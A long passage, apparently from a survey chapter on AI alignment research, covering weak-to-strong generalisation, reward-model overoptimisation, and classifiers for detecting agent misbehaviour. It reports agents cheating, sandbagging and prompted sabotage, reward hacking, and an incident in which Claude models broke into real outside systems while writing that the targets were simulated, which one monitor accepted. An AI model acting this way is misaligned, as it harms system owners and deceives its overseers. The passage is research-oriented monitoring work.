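On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, with the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, large models typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more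 than 20%.

Adding more labels from a weak model doesn't necessarily help. With unlimited examples, a large model would eventually learn to copy the small model exactly, including its mistakes, and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues observed the beginning of this effect. When the large model was far stronger than its labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak required correct labels.

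The experiment may also have been too easy, because GPT-4's pretraining text was full of human judgements about the same kinds of task, including examples of good answers. A future model may have no such examples for questions beyond human ability. It may also predict people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 predicted a small model's.

Burns and colleagues tested their models on data like the training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with smaller reward models and tested each one on datasets it hadn't trained on. The datasets included NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. This table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, except in the last row, where a separate model learned from each dataset's own labels.

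| Reward model | Labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1B) | Original | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large (8B) | From the small model | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large, with anchoring | From the small model | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large | Original | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, trained on the tested dataset | Original | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

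The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels lost more than 18 points of accuracy when tested on Anthropic's data. Across all the datasets and models, reward models trained on weak labels from one dataset were 6.37 points less accurate on a second dataset than models trained on that second dataset. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of those points to the change of dataset and the other 1.15 to the weak labels.

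Some of the loss probably comes from the labels rather than from a failure to generalise. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and the two groups of labellers worked under different instructions. A reward model that has learned one group's standard perfectly will still get some of the other group's labels wrong. Anthropic's labels are also noisy, so even a model trained on them was right only 72.6% of the time.

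The results modestly supported the weak-to-strong hope. The large models trained in the ordinary way on weak labels beat their small labellers in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets. For the row labelled "with anchoring", the researchers added a penalty when the large model's internal activations moved too far from those of a frozen copy of the original model. This resembles a KL penalty, but acts on activations instead of the probabilities of answers. It lengthened training by about 14% in one run and cut the average loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23.

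Anchoring did not reduce the 5.22-point loss from the change of dataset, and it didn't always work. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's data was right 56.8% of the time with anchoring, less often than the small model that had labelled its training data. Labels from the new setting would probably help more here than further work on the old labels.

### Predicting what will carry over

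Developers could allocate labels better if they knew in advance which standards would transfer. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied such transfer in policies rather than reward models. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and trained separate copies of four language models on one value each. They then measured how each copy's behaviour changed on the other values. A pair of values scored 0.5 if training on one fixed half of the cases in which the original model had acted against the other.

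The researchers then tried to predict these scores without doing the training. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a rank correlation of only 0.05 between predicted and actual effects (1 would be a perfect ranking). The best methods compared the model's activations while it processed examples of behaviour for and against each value, and reached 0.45. One method they tested subtracts average activations, much as mass mean shift does.

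How similar two standards sound is therefore an unreliable guide to how training on one will affect the other. A correlation of 0.45 could help a team decide which side effects to test first, but it is too weak to replace the tests. Liu and colleagues also measured the effects of a fixed amount of training on each value, which differs from a situation where a policy keeps searching for answers that a reward model overrates.

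## Learning from few examples of misbehaviour, and carrying over to new tasks

A reward model learns from as many bad answers as good ones, because every comparison contains one of each. A classifier meant to catch agents that sabotage their work or deceive their users can learn from millions of aligned transcripts, but it has few real examples of serious misbehaviour.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI agents, ran into this shortage when it built a dataset for checking such classifiers. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Staff searched existing transcripts for suspicious keywords and unusual scores, and found 103 in which an agent had cheated without being told to. They also looked for *sandbagging* (doing badly on purpose), but found no severe examples. So they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or avoid finishing them,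 producing another 1,505 transcripts. A second model then removed any mention of these instructions from the agent's written reasoning.

METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler sabotage. The best language model it tested detected sandbagging with an AUC of 0.91, but that figure is based almost entirely on sandbagging that people had prompted.

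Aligned examples are plentiful, but some are probably mislabelled. METR presumed 8,229 transcripts to be harmless without anyone checking them, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of natural cheating examples.

The most serious events are rarer still. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Seven transcripts are very few to train a classifier on, though the search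 covered only one kind of misbehaviour and so doesn't measure the rate of misalignment in general.

### Mistake or deception

Even a real example can be hard to label. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write tests for a safety filter, and the agent leaves out the one kind of input on which the filter fails. This is a mistake if the agent didn't know about the weakness, but sabotage if it knew and wanted the filter to pass. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so a labeller who sees only the text would have to guess the agent's intent.

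In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were part of a simulation. It later judged the same behaviour misaligned, largely because of experiments on the models. In one, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript, with clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In another, they showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which recognised them as real much more often than the original had.

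Labellers who saw only the transcript could easily have accepted the model's explanation, as one of Anthropic's automated monitors did when the company tested it on this incident.

Labelling an agent's actions rather than its motives avoids part of the problem, because labellers can often tell from a transcript whether the agent did something dangerous that nobody had asked for. But a classifier trained on such labels doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate attack, so a policy trained on its scores would receive the same penalty for both.

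### Counting the misses

People can measure a classifier's precision directly by reading everything it flags. The true positive rate is much harder to measure because it depends on how many misaligned transcripts the classifier didn't flag.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million transcripts. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find that 300 are misaligned, so precision is 30%. They then read a random sample of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and find none that are misaligned. The table shows how many unflagged transcripts could still be misaligned, at 95% confidence.

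| Unflagged transcripts read, all aligned | Possible misses | Lowest plausible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 23% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 75% |
| 90,000 | about 32 | 90% |

If reviewers read 3,000 transcripts and find no misalignment, the classifier might have caught all of it or less than a quarter. Reading 90,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise misalignment, which the previous examples make doubtful.

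Developers can instead plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the classifier catches. This takes much less work, but it measures the true positive rate only for planted examples, and natural ones may be harder to spot. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that had also had internet access. Staff found that set by chance while preparing material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident.

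### Borrowing labels from a related task

If examples of the target behaviour are scarce, developers can train on examples of a similar behaviour that are easier to collect. Martin and Roger tested this on five datasets with three open-weight Qwen3 models, which have 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Examples | What the classifier has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Does the user want help with a cyberattack or similar crime? |
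| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Does the user want help with causing chemical harm? |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | Is the review positive? |
| Agent transcripts | 4,000 | Did the agent do something dangerous that nobody requested? |
| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | Did the model secretly work on a maths problem while answering a biology question? |

The cyber and chemical datasets needed no human labellers. A language model invented users and scenarios, then wrote conversations that a classifier should either block or allow. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and the researchers used its grades to filter them. The labels were cheap partly because the researchers instructed the model writing the conversations to avoid ambiguous cases.

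The classifier receives a written standard and a transcript, and answers with a single token, "1" for yes or "0" for no. Its score is

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

where P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two tokens. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the score is 0.75. Training changes the model only to make the correct token more likely. It doesn't teach the model to explain its verdict.

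The 75% figure given earlier means that training on cyber harm alone produced 75% of the improvement in AUC that came from training directly on agent transcripts. For example, if direct training had raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyber harm would have raised it to 0.89. The researchers tested both classifiers, including the directly trained one, in two coding environments absent from the training data.

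The other datasets helped less with agent transcripts, so the choice of related task matters. Training on film reviews helped surprisingly well with covert reasoning, partly because the untrained model's scores were so badly calibrated on this task that training on almost any classification task improved them. A gain on a new task therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned much about misbehaviour.

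Related examples still helped when some examples of the target behaviour were available. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving when its training data contained 14 times as many cyber conversations as agent transcripts. Martin and Roger had thought such a mixture might produce little more than a cyber-harm classifier. A team with a few thousand agent transcripts could therefore add tens of thousands of machine-written conversations instead of paying people to find more misbehaviour.

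Some resistance to manipulation also carried over. The researchers added text to the cyber requests to trick the classifier into judging them harmless, then trained it on the correct labels. This made the classifier harder to fool when similar text appeared in an agent's own messages. However, the benefit depended on how fast the model learned, and well-tuned training without the added text worked almost as well.

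Single-token training even improved the verdicts the model gave after reasoning, although the training included no reasoning. After training on cyber harm, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94. When asked to summarise agent transcripts, the trained model was also more likely to describe the dangerous actions as suspicious.

These results are encouraging for closely related tasks, but they come mainly from one family of models and a small set of tasks. The dangerous actions were also side tasks in test environments, and each had a clear label. The experiments don't show how well the same training would work for sabotage that resembles an ordinary mistake.

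### Ignoring the question

The single-task classifiers sometimes failed because they had learned to ignore the written standard. Every transcript in the cyber harm training came with the same question, so a model could get every label right either by reading the question or by answering "yes" to anything harmful. Both rules produced the same labels, as obedience and brevity did in the length trap.

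A model trained to recognise cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although the question was only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this *overflowing*. If developers used the model's scores to penalise a policy, they would penalise behaviour that their rule didn't cover.

They call the other failure *sticking*. One example is the model that kept answering its old question when asked about French users, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. A classifier that sticks fails on familiar inputs and works better on unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of the usual worry about distribution shift. If a developer revised a rule and only rewrote the prompt, the classifier might keep giving verdicts based on the old rule.

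Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly weakened the classifier on its original task. These instructions ask for many different things, so the model once again has to read each one.

The order of training matters because classification examples have far fewer tokens to learn from than instruction examples. One experiment used 3,000 classification examples, each with one token to learn from, and 200,000 instruction examples that averaged about 4,000 tokens. The totals were 3,000 tokens and about 800 million. Training normally averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so the classification examples had almost no influence when the two sets were shuffled together. When the model learned classification first and instructions afterwards, it performed about as well as a model trained on classification alone, at all three sizes. Giving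 the classification examples 125 times their usual weight also helped.

### A handful of real examples

A developer may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour and no close substitute. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten such "positive" examples. They asked whether it was better to use equally few negative examples or all the negatives available.

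The experiments covered two tasks. In one, probes read the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam emails, with up to 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives. In the other, probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers, with up to 340 negatives. In the dishonesty test, the model first answers neutral questions that establish what it believes, then is pressured to answer differently. This makes intent easier to label, because a model that has just given the right answer is unlikely to give a wrong one out of ignorance.

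With so many negatives, a probe could get a low loss by classifying every example as negative. For most kinds of probe, the researchers prevented this by giving the rare class more weight. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email would count 350 times as much as an ordinary one.

Using all the negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. The table gives the average gain over balanced training for the five best kinds of probe. The TPR is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

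| Test | Real positives | Change in AUC | Change in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

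The extra negative examples cost almost nothing, so they are worth adding for the gains on familiar data. But those gains did not carry over reliably even from spam emails to spam text messages, a much smaller change than from one kind of sabotage to another. This is probably because thousands of ordinary emails train a probe to recognise ordinary emails, which helps little with text messages.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. For the best probes, doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised AUC by 0.026 and TPR by 10.4 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance usually got worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have started learning GPT-4o-mini's style.

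Both tasks are easier than the one developers care about. Language models can already recognise spam, and the researchers kept only examples that the underlying model interpreted correctly. They also used test results to choose the five best kinds of probe. A team with three real cases of sabotage would have no such test set, and so no good way to tell which probe is reliable.

### When the classifier writes its own labels

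Martin and Roger also tried training without any correct labels. Their procedure relied on two earlier findings: the models judged transcripts better when they reasoned first, and single-token training improved their reasoned verdicts. It worked as follows:

1. The model reasons about every transcript in the training set and gives a verdict on each.
2. The researchers treat these verdicts as labels and train the model to give them immediately, as a single token.
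3. The newly trained model reasons about the same transcripts again, and its verdicts replace the old labels.

The model improved in each of five rounds and ended up performing nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. For a developer with many unlabelled transcripts, this would reduce the cost of labels to the cost of running the model.

The procedure can correct mistakes that have nothing in common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are misaligned and the model's reasoning misses 30 of them at random. Most aligned and misaligned transcripts still have the right label, so training may teach the model a rule that catches some of the 30 in the next round. But suppose the model misses 20 of the 100 because it labels a transcript "aligned" whenever the agent claims to be in a simulation. All 20 then enter training with the wrong label, which makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

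Researchers have studied this risk more closely in mathematics, where they can check the answers. In one common method, a model answers a problem many times and receives a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated what happens to the share p of answers that agree with the most common one. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy after one round has the share

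p_new = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p starts at 40% and β is 1, p rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training makes a popular wrong answer just as probable.

In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on majority answers at first worked as well as training on correct ones. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Better settings delayed the fall, but even the most stable ones led to a collapse after about 1,000 training steps. The researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. For 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

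Wrong labels were not always harmful. Training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when label-free training works. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder problems. This is a serious drawback because developers most need label-free methods for cases that people can't judge.

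Martin and Roger's procedure has an advantage over majority voting because reasoning gives the model better labels than its immediate answers would. The advantage should last only as long as reasoning makes the labels more accurate. Five rounds on one kind of dataset are also not enough to rule out a later decline.

A model also can't label by a standard it doesn't already have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The label-free method, given only the instruction to pick the better poem, did no better than guessing. The same could happen with a company's own rules for its agents unless the prompt states them fully.

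*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods under less favourable conditions. One method, like the procedure above, fed the model's earlier verdicts back to it, but as examples in a prompt instead of through training. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead, apparently because leaning was more salient to the models than truth.

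Another test recreated the shortage of misbehaviour by giving the methods a training set that was 99% or 100% safe. They then had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. No method that learned from this set had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, had an AUC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

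Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the model, so Martin and Roger's procedure might do better, but nobody has shown that it works under these conditions. A small set of correct labels would help catch a failure. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found the same rise and collapse in mathematics, and found that a few problems with known answers were enough to show when to stop training. For sabotage or deception, such a check needs confirmed cases that the model itself did not label. Without them, the model's judgements could become more consistent each round while it kept missing the same transcripts.

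## How far a learned reward can be pushed before it fails

In the mathematics experiments without labels, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The same thing can happen with a reward model trained on good labels. *Overoptimisation* begins when raising a learned score further worsens the behaviour it is meant to measure. To find that point, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and human ratings are too expensive for that.

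Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

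One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10 sampling, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The small model scored this answer 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge. So the gold model also makes errors, and the experiment measures how far the small models depart from the gold model rather than from human judgement.

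### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Single questions like this one are erratic, but averages over many questions followed a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues described it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. The number α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

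Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β·d. The values of α and β in this table are invented.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
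| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In the first row, the best number of answers to draw, n, is about 147. When n is 22,000, d is 3 and the gold score is 0.75, so using 150 times as much computation loses a quarter of the gain. With the slightly better reward model in the second row, the best n is about 1,400.

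The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

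KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. A KL penalty made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, but didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings, and a later result suggests that the way a policy moves matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. In theory, k stages of this should end at the same policy as one stage with a penalty k times weaker, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.

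The gold score falls behind the learned one for two reasons. The first is that any high score is partly luck. If the reward model's errors are random noise that varies as much as true quality does, only half of a gain in the learned score is real. Such noise slows the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. The second reason is the distribution shift that the policy itself causes, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the fall.

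### What more labels buy

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α hardly changed with the reward model's size. The last two rows of the table show how much a modest fall in β can matter when α hardly changes. A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

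More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, 2,000 comparisons cost $2,600 and 90,000 cost $117,000.

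Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out a rule for the number of labels. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

When a policy has moved only a little from its starting point, the distance it has moved, K, limits how much it can improve, and more labels won't help. Once K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of labelled comparisons, the labels become the limit. The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that the comparisons can identify only a limited number of good answers.

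The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. It also held with as few as 600 comparisons, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to the older models.

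The returns on labels are therefore poor. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would increase the gain by 12% while raising the cost from $13,000 to $130,000. The theory also implies that, with ten times as many labels, optimisation should go only about 2.3 units of KL divergence further, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing ten times as many samples. The experiments tested the height of the peak but not this advice on where to stop, and they used neither human labels nor reinforcement learning.

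### A small average error and a bad policy

These curves are averages from particular models, and they can't rule out much worse failures. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues, shows that low error on the training data does not guarantee low *regret*, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy.

Suppose an agent tidies a company's files. In 99.9% of runs it does the job properly, and the true reward is 0. In the other 0.1% it deletes a backup, and the true reward is −1, but the reward model scores the deletion +1, as if it were thorough work. The reward model scores every other run correctly, so its average error is only 0.002. If people check 1,000 ordinary runs, there is a 37% chance that they see no deleted backup.

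As in the earlier example of an overrated answer, a weak KL penalty lets this one error dominate the policy's behaviour. When the penalty strength β is 1, the optimal policy deletes the backup in 0.3% of runs, but when β is 0.1, it does so in 95.7%. The reward model's average error on ordinary runs is the same in both cases, because that average gives almost no weight to deleting the backup. Best-of-n sampling is just as vulnerable, because with 1,000 draws there is a 63% chance that at least one deletes the backup, and it will be selected because the reward model scores it highest.

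*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on regret for best-of-n sampling. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. Another part grows as √(n·ε²), because a badly overrated answer is also more likely to turn up. Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's answers. Too large an n therefore causes overoptimisation, and developers may have no way of knowing what is too large for a given prompt.

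### What restores a guarantee

The starting model has to produce good answers often enough for its errors there to be informative. Huang and colleagues measure this by *coverage*:

C = average, over the good policy's answers, of π_good(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

C is 1 if the good policy and the starting model are identical. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, which the starting model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. For every method of choosing answers, there are cases in which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With the ε² of 0.004 from the backup example and a C of 100, this lower bound is about 0.16. Reducing it requires a better reward model or a starting model that already behaves well more often.

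Coverage isn't enough without the right penalty. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. For a policy that always deletes the backup, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is about 500. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy deletes the backup in 1.1% of runs under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 95.7% under the KL penalty.

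With a well-chosen β, this method keeps regret to about √(C·ε²), the best possible up to a constant, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, while this method's accuracy did not fall. However, the penalty discourages rare actions whether they are mistakes or excellent choices. If the unusual action in the example had really been worth +1, the policy would still have taken it in only 1.1% of runs.

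Other guarantees also depend on how well the data cover the policy and on the error in the learned reward. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) assumes that the preference data cover the policy one hopes to find, and adds a term to the training objective for imitating good answers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lowers a policy's estimated reward more when the data cover it less well. In practice nobody knows the coverage or the error exactly, so these theorems are more useful for designing a training method than for judging whether a particular run is safe.

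### Repairing the reward model

Some remedies try to make the reward model itself more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that the new output layer of a reward model begins with random weights, which can damage what the language model learned in pretraining. They keep the original text-producing layer alongside it and train both at once:

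total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

Here α is the weight on the text loss, which in the simplest version trains the model to write the preferred answers. The internal activations then have to remain useful for both writing and scoring.

Yang and colleagues compared this with an ensemble, in which three reward models score each answer and developers take the average or the lowest score. The table shows accuracy after training on 400,000 comparisons.

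| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment (new) | MT-Bench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With the text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

One model with the text loss did about as well as three ordinary ones or better, without the need to train three. The paper also reports less overoptimisation in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. That result is more relevant here than accuracy on a fixed test set.

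An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. If one of three models scores deleting a backup too high, taking the lowest score removes the error. But if all three were trained on high ratings for thorough tidying, they may all score the deletion too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how the members' errors vary together, and does not claim that averaging the members' scores is optimal.

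A reward model can also learn from the policy as it changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's internal activations looked different when it was exploiting such a flaw, so the paper's method feeds these activations to the reward model during training.

### Labels where the policy is going

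The theory suggests a more direct remedy: collecting labels on the answers that the optimised policy will give. Meta did this for Llama 2 with its weekly batches of new comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β·d·log k to the gold score. At the peak in the third row of the earlier table, four rounds would add 1.9 to a score of 1.36. That is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test it.

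Developers who can't afford new labels may be able to reuse a selection of old ones. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training, picked the 2,000 existing comparisons whose answers most resembled the policy's current output, and retrained the reward model on those. They measured resemblance in four ways, which produced four policies. After two rounds, these policies beat a policy trained with 2,000 random comparisons 53–59% of the time. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 comparisons, two of the four won 55% of the time and the other two won 41%. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, a very small model from 2019, and an AI model judged the answers, so this is only weak evidence that a small set of relevant comparisons can work as well as a much larger set.

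Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, look for the reward's errors before the real training starts. Their method, *envelope sampling*, has four steps:

1. Optimise a trial policy against the uncorrected reward.
2. Draw outputs from the trial policy, giving extra weight to its less likely ones.
3. Have experts label those outputs, and correct the reward.
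4. Go back to the original model and train it on the corrected reward.

The researchers tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. They corrected the judge's written instructions using only eight labelled notes, drawn either from the original model or by envelope sampling.

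| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected by envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after optimisation against this judge. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary samples still left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%. Only 116 possible answers needed labels, but finding them all took more than 14,000 ordinary samples, compared with about 450 envelope samples.

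This is strong evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. But the trivia test allowed only two answers per question, and the "expert" labels on the clinical notes came from GPT-5.6 instead of physicians. The theory also assumes that the uncorrected reward is already close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify. A trial policy can only reveal errors that its own behaviour exposes, and people still have to recognise them, which is harder if the policy has learned to deceive.

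### Many imperfect standards instead of one

These remedies all try to repair a single score. In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed using many imperfect standards and asking whether a model that meets some of them also meets unseen ones. They call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

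Each standard has three parts: a loss ℓ that measures bad behaviour, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for what is acceptable. For a self-driving car, one standard might limit how far the car strays from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in dangerous situations. If T is the distribution from which the standards come, the aim is to find a model h that minimises

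P over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ ]

This is the chance that the model fails a randomly drawn standard. Once a model meets a standard's threshold, doing better on that standard doesn't lower this chance, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians. The threshold also removes the reason to push any one score as high as possible.

The theory gives a definite answer for checking a finished model. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want 95% confidence that the model misses at most 5% of standards by more than 0.1. They need

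standards: 2·log(1/0.05) / 0.05, or 120

examples per standard: log 2 / (2 · 0.1²), or 35

The total is 4,200 examples, which would cost about $5,500 at $1.30 each. The model has to pass all 120 standards, and even a good model may fail one by chance. Developers have to finalize the model before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new standards for the next test.

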